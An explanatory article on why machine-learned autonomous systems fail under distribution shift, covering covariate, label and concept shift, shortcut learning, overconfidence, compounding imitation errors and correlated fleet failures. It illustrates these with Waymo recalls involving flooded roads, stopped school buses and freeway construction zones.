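# Failures of autonomous systems outside their training distribution, and why routine reliability makes them harder to catch

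## What does it mean for a system to be outside its training distribution?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of safety methods, uses "autonomous system" to mean a combination of software, machines and people that can act with little or no human supervision. This definition covers driverless taxis, warehouse robots, delivery drones and AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Most of these systems now depend on machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to collected examples instead of writing a rule for each situation. The model usually works well in situations that resemble the examples and less predictably in others. When a system rarely fails, the people watching it have little reason to look closely, so they may take longer to notice a failure.

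Suppose a self-driving car trained mostly on dry roads reaches a flooded one. Learned components turn its sensor readings into a description of the scene, a planner chooses a path, and low-level controllers steer and brake to follow it. The learned components were trained on examples that each pair a sensor reading, x, with a right answer, y, such as "clear road" or "obstacle". The training distribution, written p(x, y), is the range of situations in those examples together with their relative frequencies. This car's training distribution includes many dry roads, some wet ones and perhaps no floods, because driving test cars into deep water to collect pictures is expensive and dangerous.

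The usual methods for fitting a model assume that the conditions of use follow the same distribution as the training data. A distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions. An individual input, such as the image of the flooded road, is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is very unlikely under the training distribution or absent from it. In May 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo filed a recall because its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

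Distribution shift describes a whole population of situations, while being out of distribution (OOD) describes a single situation, so either can occur without the other. A car may meet one very strange object in a year of otherwise familiar driving. It may also spend a whole trip in shifted conditions even though each thing it meets is familiar. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) give the example of weather in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. Engineers shuffle together images from many trips in all kinds of weather, but a car on any one trip will probably meet only one kind. If its vision is poor in rain, its errors will cluster on rainy trips rather than spread evenly over the year.

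### Kinds of distribution shift

The training distribution p(x, y) can be written as either p(x) p(y|x) or p(y) p(x|y). Here p(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and p(x|y) is the probability of an input given the answer. The common names for distribution shifts depend on which factor changes.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, p(y|x), stays the same. The standard example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Darkness changes nearly every pixel but not the correct labels; as *CaDrift* (2026) observes, what counts as a car does not depend on the weather. The change can also come from inside a vehicle. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, sensor mounts that work loose and vibrate, and a software module that calculates in Celsius when the rest of the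 system expects Fahrenheit.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines semantic shift as the appearance of object classes absent from the training data. Suppose a classifier sorts everything on the road into cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and a loose horse walks into the lane. The classifier may cope with darkness, but it cannot label the horse correctly because "horse" is not one of its possible outputs.

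Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, p(y), without a change in what members of each class look like, p(x|y). Sinha and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that moves to a country with more pedestrians. Each pedestrian looks much like those in the training data, but the detector can still misjudge ambiguous cases. Suppose a dark shape at the kerb appears 20 times as often when a pedestrian is there as when nobody is. If pedestrians stood at 1% of kerbs in the training data, the odds that the shape is a person are 20 to 99, or about 17%. If they stand at 10% of kerbs in the new city, the odds are 20 to 9, or about 69%. A detector that still uses the old frequencies will dismiss a shape that is more likely than not to be a person.

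Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), the relation between the input and the right answer. Sinha and colleagues illustrate it with a drone whose actuators slowly degrade, until a learned model of how the drone responds to commands becomes dangerously inaccurate. Similarly, a car with worn brakes needs a longer distance to stop from the same speed with the same brake pressure. The relation can also change abruptly when something the sensors do not measure, such as the depth of water on the flooded road, takes a new value. In nearly every training image, a smooth, grey, shining surface meant wet asphalt and the right answer was to drive on, but the same image may now show half a metre of water.

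Real events seldom fit just one of these categories. The flood also adds reflections, which are a covariate shift, and may bring floating debris of a kind absent from the training images. Shifts also differ in pace. *CaDrift* distinguishes abrupt changes from gradual ones, in which old and new conditions coexist for a while, and from incremental ones, in which conditions change slightly at every step. Old conditions can also return, as winter does. According to *Drift Happens* (2026), researchers have mostly studied fixed differences between two datasets, and much less often drift that unfolds over time in real settings.

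Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" to cover changes in both labels and concepts, and count the arrival of a new class as a label shift. The categories still apply to software, however. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the large general-purpose models on which AI agents run, sorts shifts in images and text into covariate, label and concept shift. An agent that answers customers' refund requests would face concept shift when the company changed its refund policy, because the same messages would then need different replies.

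### Unfamiliar conditions, the operational design domain and failure

The maker of a driverless car specifies a separate boundary, called the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines it as the operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed, including limits on environment, place and time of day and the presence or absence of certain road features. People write this boundary in words, but nobody can write out the training distribution in full, because it is a property of a body of data. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) makes the same distinction between a domain that humans describe by weather, road features and traffic, and the distribution of pixels and laser points that a network receives.

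A system's operational design domain and its training distribution can change independently. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reported that after the flooding recall, Waymo tightened its weather-related operating limits while engineers worked on a permanent fix. Tightening those limits immediately shrinks the operational design domain but doesn't change the data used to train the cars.

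Hodge and colleagues show the difference with a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside the domain but barely present in the training distribution, and the model may never learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that is in both the domain and the training data because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the car will then misread that sign.

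Training data can also include conditions outside those a system is designed for. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a model that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. In a public set of 12,212 synthetic training images, only 7,868 (about 64%) had aircraft positions and attitudes within their operational design domain. They discarded the rest, which would otherwise have trained the model on approaches it was not intended to fly.

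We can't tell from either boundary where the model will be wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 93.7% accuracy. As they brightened the photographs in steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step, the photographs already looked different from the training images, but the network still classified four out of five correctly. It also misclassified some images it had already seen, getting 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong.

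Guérin and colleagues then considered what would happen if familiar and unfamiliar inputs could be separated perfectly. In one group of 18 tests, the unfamiliar images all showed new kinds of object. This is the easiest case, because the network must get every one of them wrong. In the median test, more than 7% of the network's errors were on familiar images, so rejecting every unfamiliar image would still have missed them. The share was larger in tests where the unfamiliar images were brightened, blurred or pixelated.

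The written boundary can mislead, as the runway experiment illustrates. Dario and colleagues' operational design domain excludes fog, yet simulated fog raised the share of images with an error only from about 20% to between 24% and 29%, depending on its density. Random noise like that from a faulty camera, which the written domain does not mention, raised the share to 32% at the mildest setting and 82% at the strongest. The 20% baseline comes from clean images, judged by a strict rule for how closely the model must outline the runway. Some of those images were also outside the operational design domain, so the baseline is not a pure measure of errors under familiar conditions.

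Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that "out-of-distribution" has no precise, generally agreed definition. Most researchers use it to mean new kinds of object, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), and some include changed inputs. The line is fairly clear for new objects, but when a picture's brightness changes gradually, someone has to choose the point at which it stops being in-distribution. Guérin and colleagues argue that only the training images themselves are indisputably in-distribution.

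It seems best to treat unfamiliarity as a loss of evidence that the system is safe. Makers of safety-critical systems assemble a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe under certain operating conditions. Hodge and colleagues point out that outside those conditions the system may still operate safely, but nobody can guarantee it.

Even when the model's output is wrong, the system may not fail. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a drone that misses a distant bird of an unknown breed will probably fly on unharmed, but one that misses a nearby tree may hit it. At high speed, missing an obstacle in a single image can make it impossible to avoid, while a slower vehicle may have several more images in which to recover. Some unfamiliar features are irrelevant to the task. Hodge and colleagues cite a robot trained to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings.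 Under a black ceiling the model's uncertainty may rise sharply, though the ceiling's colour doesn't affect whether the robot will bump into a chair. This is why Sinha and colleagues want engineers to judge the competence of the whole system, from sensors to brakes, and to treat one model's accuracy as only part of it.

### Who can catch a failure

On the flooded road, the car has the first chance to catch the problem. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should detect when the conditions of its operational design domain no longer hold, then either hand control back to a human driver or bring itself to a minimum-risk condition. This fallback, which is what the system does when it can no longer be trusted, needs as much thought as the detection, because a robot must always do something next. Sinha and colleagues note that a drone that lands when it is uncertain must avoid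 landing on a busy road.

Engineers can add a runtime monitor, which is software that watches another system during use and signals when that system should not be trusted. There may also be an operator, a person responsible for watching the system and stepping in, whether from the driver's seat, a remote control room or a computer screen. Operators are much more likely to step in if something prompts them to. If the car classifies the flood as wet asphalt and drives on at a steady speed, no alarm or odd movement alerts the operator until the wheels are in the water. Engineers call this a silent failure, and only an operator who is already looking at the road has a chance of catching it in time.

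The operator's role depends on the type of operation. The engineering association SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the software may steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver remains in charge, according to Choi's *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation*. This is supervised driving, and the driver is responsible for noticing a flood that the software misses. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the system performs the complete driving task from Level 3 upwards. In driverless operation, no human needs to serve as the fallback within the operational design domain. Remote staff may still assist, but the vehicle has to reach a safe state without them.

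The company and the regulator act last, after the event. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on real roads and to fit equipment that records safety-relevant data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley, writing about the draft, adds that manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant occurrences and use what they learn to revise their list of hazards. This comes too late for the car in the flood, but it may protect the next one, since engineers can retrain the model on the new data or narrow the operational design domain. They have to choose carefully what to record. Sinha and colleagues warn against saving data only when an incident occurs, because incidents are extremely rare in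 a reliable system even when its learned components often make errors, and most of those errors would go unrecorded.

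## Why does a usually reliable system fail when conditions change?

### Training minimises average error

Engineers train a model by adjusting its parameters until its average error on the collected examples is as low as they can get it. With N examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with a right answer yᵢ, they minimise

(1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and the loss L measures how wrong it is. This average estimates the expected loss under the training distribution, so each kind of situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. If a share q of the examples are unusual, then

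average loss = (1 − q) × (loss on routine examples) + q × (loss on unusual examples).

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a model can score well on average if it is roughly right on the inputs that carry most of the probability. If unusual situations make up 0.1% of the training data, cutting the loss on routine situations by 0.01 lowers the average loss more than cutting the loss on unusual ones by 9. Situations absent from the data have no weight in the average, so training doesn't constrain what the model does in them.

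Rare examples gain influence late in training, because they account for most of the remaining loss once the loss on routine examples is close to zero. But if one example in 1,000 is rare, a training set of 100,000 contains only 100 of them, and a large network can fit each one individually without learning a rule that works on new ones. Sinha and colleagues note that a model may do badly on rare inputs even when the conditions of use match the training distribution exactly.

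The same arithmetic applies to failures in use. Suppose 99.9% of situations are routine and a system fails in 0.01% of them, while the other 0.1% are unusual and it fails in 40% of those. Its overall failure rate is 0.999 × 0.01% + 0.001 × 40%, or about 0.05%. Four fifths of the failures come from the unusual situations, although only one situation in a thousand is unusual.

Suppose the weather turns, or the company expands to a new city, and unusual cases rise to 2% of the total. The system is unchanged, but its overall failure rate rises about sixteenfold, to 0.81%. To bring the rate back to 0.05%, engineers would have to cut failures in unusual cases from 40% to about 2%. Improving routine performance would hardly help, because routine failures contribute only about 0.01 percentage points of the 0.81%.

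### Shortcut learning

Many rules can fit the same training examples. Some rely on cues that accompany the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, and Geirhos and colleagues call these rules shortcuts. In one of their examples, a classifier recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, because grass was a good predictor of "cow" in its training pictures. In another, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia using how common the disease was there.

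Ordinary testing can't expose a shortcut, because engineers usually set aside a random part of their data as the test set, and the misleading cue works just as well there.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, deliberately produced a shortcut in a real robot arm. The arm ran π0, a general-purpose robot policy (a learned model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements). They trained it further on two sets of demonstrations, one that always paired camera viewpoint A with one instruction and another that always paired viewpoint B with a different instruction. When they gave the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first task. It succeeded in only 20% of tests in which the viewpoint and instruction pairs were swapped.

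The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, so the viewpoint no longer identified the task. Success on the swapped tests rose to 75% and the confusion between tasks disappeared. Generating artificial images of each set from the other's viewpoint raised success only to 55%.

Xing and colleagues also derived how closely two such sets tie an irrelevant factor, like viewpoint, to a relevant one, like the task. Their measure, normalised mutual information, runs from 0 when the factors are unrelated to 1 when each determines the other. If the two sets share no viewpoints or tasks, it equals 4/(C + 4), where C is the variety within the sets, measured as the sum of the entropies, in bits, of each set's viewpoints and tasks. The measure is 1 when each set has one viewpoint and one task, because C is then 0. It falls to a third when each set has four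 equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, which makes C 8.

Not all added variety helps. In a simulated version of the experiment, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. A smaller model's success on unfamiliar pairings of task and viewpoint then dropped to zero. A large dataset doesn't remove the problem either. Xing and colleagues also examined three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three instead reached for a can of Coke, a task found in only one part of the collection.

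### High confidence far from the training data

A system that became less confident in unfamiliar conditions could slow down or ask for help. Many neural networks remain confident instead. A classifier typically computes a score fₖ(x) for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

confidence in class k = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ(x)).

A classifier's confidence depends only on the gaps between its scores. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that in ReLU networks, a very common kind, these gaps grow without limit in almost every direction away from the data. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score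 is a linear function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a.

The proof multiplies an input x by a growing factor α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, αx eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate as α grows. As long as no two classes have the same rate in that region, the class with the highest rate gains an ever larger lead, and its confidence approaches 100%. With two classes and a lead of 0.5α, for example, confidence is 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. This rise in confidence isn't based on evidence, since there may be no training examples near αx.

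The theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on real images. A network trained on ten classes of small photographs had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of those classes. On images of house numbers, which belonged to none of the classes, its average confidence was still 80%.

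They then trained the network to be unsure about random noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. This worked best on inputs that were obviously strange. Confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs, but confidence stayed at 76% on another collection of small photographs that looked more like the training images.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later changed the network's design by adding an extra class, and proved that confidence then cannot become arbitrarily high, because the extra class outweighs the original ones far from the data. Unlimited overconfidence therefore affects common designs but not every possible classifier. The guarantee covers only very distant inputs, so a classifier can still make confident errors on moderately unfamiliar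 ones, such as a flooded road that looks like wet asphalt.

### Small errors that compound

A system's own actions can also cause distribution shift. Suppose a car drifts 30 centimetres from the centre of its lane. Its next camera image shows the road from a position that careful human drivers rarely occupied in the training recordings, so the car is more likely to steer badly again and drift further.

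Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for models that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. Let ε be the probability that the model chooses a wrong action in the situations the expert visits, and let T be the number of steps in the task. Each step costs between 0 and 1. If J(π) is the model's expected total cost and J(π*) the expert's, then

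J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The square arises because the first error can occur at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and the model may then keep making errors for up to T more steps. With an error rate of 0.01% and a task of 100 steps, the extra cost could reach 1. If errors had no effect on later steps, it would be at most 0.01. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the worst case. Some problems show this quadratic growth, but in many tasks the cost grows more slowly.

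Recording more expert behaviour may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart in a video game by copying a human player. Adding more of the player's laps did not make the program fall off the track less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a program trained the same way often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings contained no examples of getting free.

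Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples. Engineers first train a model on the expert's demonstrations. They then let the model act, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert for the right action in each. They add these answers to the dataset, retrain the model, and repeat. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

With DAgger, the extra loss grows roughly as uTε, where T is the number of steps in the task and ε is the error rate in situations the model itself reaches. The factor u is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, as when a car drifts from the centre of its lane, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, as when a car drives into deep water,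 u may be as large as T and DAgger's advantage disappears.

Later work shows that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic in some settings and too optimistic in others. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the bound can be linear in T even without DAgger. Their result applies when engineers use the same model at every step and train it with the logarithmic loss, which penalises confident errors heavily. The expert must also act deterministically, and the model must be capable of representing the expert's behaviour exactly.

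The problem is worse for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as angles and forces. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system naturally damps small disturbances. They also found that it can help to collect demonstrations from a wider spread of situations, to use action chunking, where the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before looking again, or to use policies that choose actions with a more complex kind of randomness.

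Action chunking is now common in robotics, but researchers have not settled why it works. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proved that sufficiently long chunks limit compounding errors however long the task is, provided the physical system is stable. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proved that a policy gets the same reduction if it chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an older observation, so the benefit can't depend on making fewer decisions. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small errors while policies were running and found that neither finishing the chunk nor replanning consistently shrank them.

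### One gap shared by a whole fleet

Every car in a robotaxi fleet may run a copy of the same model. If that model mistakes a certain kind of flood for wet asphalt, all the cars will probably make the same mistake. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) contrasts this with human operators, whose differences give some protection against all failing at once.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten cars will fail on a typical day, and more than 20 almost never will. If instead every failure comes from a storm that arrives one day in a hundred, all 1,000 cars fail on that day and none fail on the other 99. The average is ten a day in both cases. But a support team large enough for ten stranded cars could not handle the storm, and the failure records from the other 99 days would not reveal the risk.

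Real fleets fall between these extremes, since cars on different streets meet different conditions. The shared model also has advantages. Lohn points out that engineers can test one piece of software in depth, while testing every human operator that thoroughly would be too slow and expensive. They can also correct the whole fleet together, as in Waymo's flooding recall, which covered 3,791 robotaxis.

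### Do larger and more varied training data help?

More varied training data can include more examples of rare conditions and break the link between a misleading cue and the right answer. Sinha and colleagues reported in 2022 that performance under distribution shift often improved most when researchers pretrained larger models on larger, more diverse datasets. Much of the newer evidence concerns vision-language-action models, robot policies usually built on large models pretrained on images and text. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

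*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) altered these tasks in seven ways, including lighting, camera viewpoint and the robot's starting state. Modest changes cut success from 95% to below 30%, and the models were especially sensitive to viewpoint and starting state. Rewording the instructions made little difference, but only because the models tended to ignore them altogether.

Policies tested in 2026 coped better. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released policies on the original tasks and on the *LIBERO-Plus* versions. All six succeeded in 96.5% to 98.1% of the original tasks, so that score barely distinguished them. Their average success on the altered tasks, excluding reworded instructions, ranged from about 71% to 85%. The remaining failures were concentrated in a few kinds of change, as these results show for two of the policies and a third tested in *RoboSeed* (2026).

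| Policy | Original tasks | Changed lighting | Moved camera | Changes to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (Wang and colleagues) | 97% | 97% | 71% | 75% |
| GR00T-N1.7 (Wang and colleagues) | 98% | 95% | 64% | 38% |
| ABot-M0 (*RoboSeed*) | 97% | 95% | 66% | 61% |

These policies differ from those of 2025 in both design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data. It does show that a policy can be almost unaffected by one kind of change and still fail often under another.

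A broader set of changes exposed larger gaps in performance. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies under 22 disturbances, each at three strengths. The disturbances affected the images, the instructions, the robot's readings of its own position, the execution of its movements and the surrounding scene. Success rates fell from 79–97% on undisturbed tasks to 40–63% on disturbed ones. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to about a third of its normal rate on average. Errors in the reported position of the robot's hand reduced it to 39% of normal, and delayed movements to 48%.

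How abruptly performance fell depended on the policy and the disturbance. In 2020 Lohn argued that the accuracy of neural networks declines gradually as inputs become less familiar, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's. Some of Chen and colleagues' results fit this description. As motion blur increased, π0.5's success rate fell to 67% of its normal level, then 36%, then 0.5%. But two other policies failed almost every time when the researchers added even the mildest distracting text to the instruction, while the remaining five kept 60% to 73% of their normal success rates.

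Running several different models would give a company little protection against fleet-wide failures when part of the view is blocked, because none of the seven policies kept more than 44% of its normal success under that condition. A mixed fleet would cope much better with the distracting text, which made only two of the policies collapse.

Engineers can often train for a condition they know causes trouble. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) describes a policy built to work with different camera arrangements. In simulation, moving the cameras to positions absent from training lowered its success rate by 0.81 percentage points, compared with 16 points for π0.5. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained a policy to choose consistent actions across viewpoints. With the camera in a new position, a real robot using this policy closed a laptop lid in 30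 of 30 attempts but completed a task with a headphone stand in only 14 of 30, up from 5 with ordinary training on several viewpoints. The headphone task required fine alignment, but depth was hard to judge from some angles, and more consistent training can't supply information the camera doesn't capture.

Agia (2026) argues in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that more data and richer pretraining will not be enough on their own, because everyday environments are too varied and keep changing. The simulated tests can't settle this, since researchers chose every disturbance in advance, but they do show rapid progress on changes that researchers have identified and can reproduce. An unidentified gap in the training data is harder to close, because nobody knows which examples to collect until the system fails or a monitor flags something unusual.

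## What do these failures look like in driverless cars?

US manufacturers must report safety defects to NHTSA and say how they will fix them, so Waymo has had to describe several robotaxi failures publicly. A recall of driverless cars may mean new software or new limits on where they can go. A car has to recognise a hazard and then respond suitably, and Waymo's reports often show which step failed. They don't show whether the training data lacked examples of the hazard, so distribution shift is at most a plausible explanation for the cases below.

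### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo wrote in its recall report to NHTSA that the car detected potentially impassable water and continued at reduced speed. The car drove into the flood, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*, but nobody was hurt.

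The car therefore detected the flood as at least a possible hazard, rather than classifying it as wet asphalt, but responded wrongly. A runtime monitor that only warned of a possible flood would have added little in San Antonio, because the car already had that information.

Waymo has not published why the car slowed instead of stopping. The car may have underestimated the depth of the water, which is hard to judge from the surface. Or the planner may have given too little weight to an uncertain warning, perhaps because stopping on a fast road is also dangerous. Better sensing would help with the first problem, but the second requires a different rule for what the car does when a hazard is uncertain.

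Waymo tightened its weather limits the same day and changed its maps to keep the cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It also suspended its San Antonio service, and Transport Topics reported in May that the cars were driving there again but not yet carrying customers. The company said it was working on more software safeguards. In a letter of 11 May 2026, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development. The interim limits can work only where someone anticipates the flood, so a car could still respond in the same faulty way to deep water from a burst water main on a dry day.

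### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, while children get on or off. From September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed such buses in Austin and Atlanta. School buses are common, and nobody has established distribution shift as a cause. The one defect that Waymo has explained followed a change the company made to its own software.

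NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some Waymo cars began stopping for school buses and then drove on. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the path, wrongly putting the rule against blocking ahead of the rule to stop for school buses.

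The features for keeping out of the way had caused no such behaviour until the predictions they received changed. As in the earlier mix-up of Celsius and Fahrenheit, one component can send another inputs that the receiving component's designers didn't anticipate, even if nothing on the road has changed.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations related to the defect, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. But the violations continued, and by 1 December Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, according to the school district (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). The district had documented 23 incidents by late January (Education Week, 2026). On 25 March 2026, a Waymo car passed another Austin school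 bus while children were boarding (Talk 1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*).

At least one of the later incidents involved a human error. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, a car in Austin stopped for a bus in January 2026 and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The software had done what engineers would want from an uncertain system by stopping and referring the question to a person.

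On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA stated in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, but it kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny reported in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

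The correction may have reduced the rate of violations even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, and the period since then is much longer. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months before the correction and 15 in the six months after it. Then 60% of the incidents would come after the correction, even though the monthly rate had halved from 5 to 2.5. Outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell without the real counts. The violations did continue, and the causes of most of the later ones remain unpublished.

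### Closed freeway lanes

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in spring 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs that they did not recognise. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction.

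The Phoenix cars failed at recognition. Waymo gave two possible reasons for the Bay Area failures, and both may apply. The system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might detect the cones but still cross the line they mark because it rates another hazard as more dangerous.

Twelve of the 13 entries are from two days, the kind of clustering to expect when a whole fleet shares one model. But the report doesn't include how many cars handled the same closures correctly, so the clustering alone can't show how consistently the model failed.

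Waymo twice restricted freeway driving while it worked on the problem, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software, which it began installing on 16 June, was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them priority over other freeway hazards. It also slowed a car when it detected a possible construction zone around it, which limits the danger even when the detection is uncertain. Waymo added better information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

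The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department cited cars repeatedly entering active construction zones and one that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while officers were holding back traffic (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

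On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, for closed freeway lanes. Rivers put the number at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. At the end of the month the company was still developing a remedy, and the California restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo has not explained in detail what caused the autumn incidents. The June software may have failed on closures like those in the spring, or the autumn closures may have differed in a way the engineers had not anticipated.

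Waymo filed another recall on the same day, this one about police officers and other emergency staff directing traffic. In the collision that prompted it, a car recognised an officer and followed their directions, but did not respond safely once something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the fleet on 6 November, before filing the recall.

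### Who noticed the failures

A car standing in floodwater is hard to overlook. The San Antonio car had no passengers, and Waymo didn't specify in its report who alerted the company, but it restricted the fleet within hours. A car that illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone finishes its trip normally, so the failure is silent unless someone is watching the bus or checking the recordings.

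Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case of the school bus defect on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The company only later recognised this as an instance of the defect. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. On 30 October, 38 days after the first known case, the company decided to send out an urgent correction.

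Outsiders were finding cases during the same weeks. NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It followed an incident in Atlanta in which a car came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around the bus, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations and the school district reported them to the police, according to Education Week.

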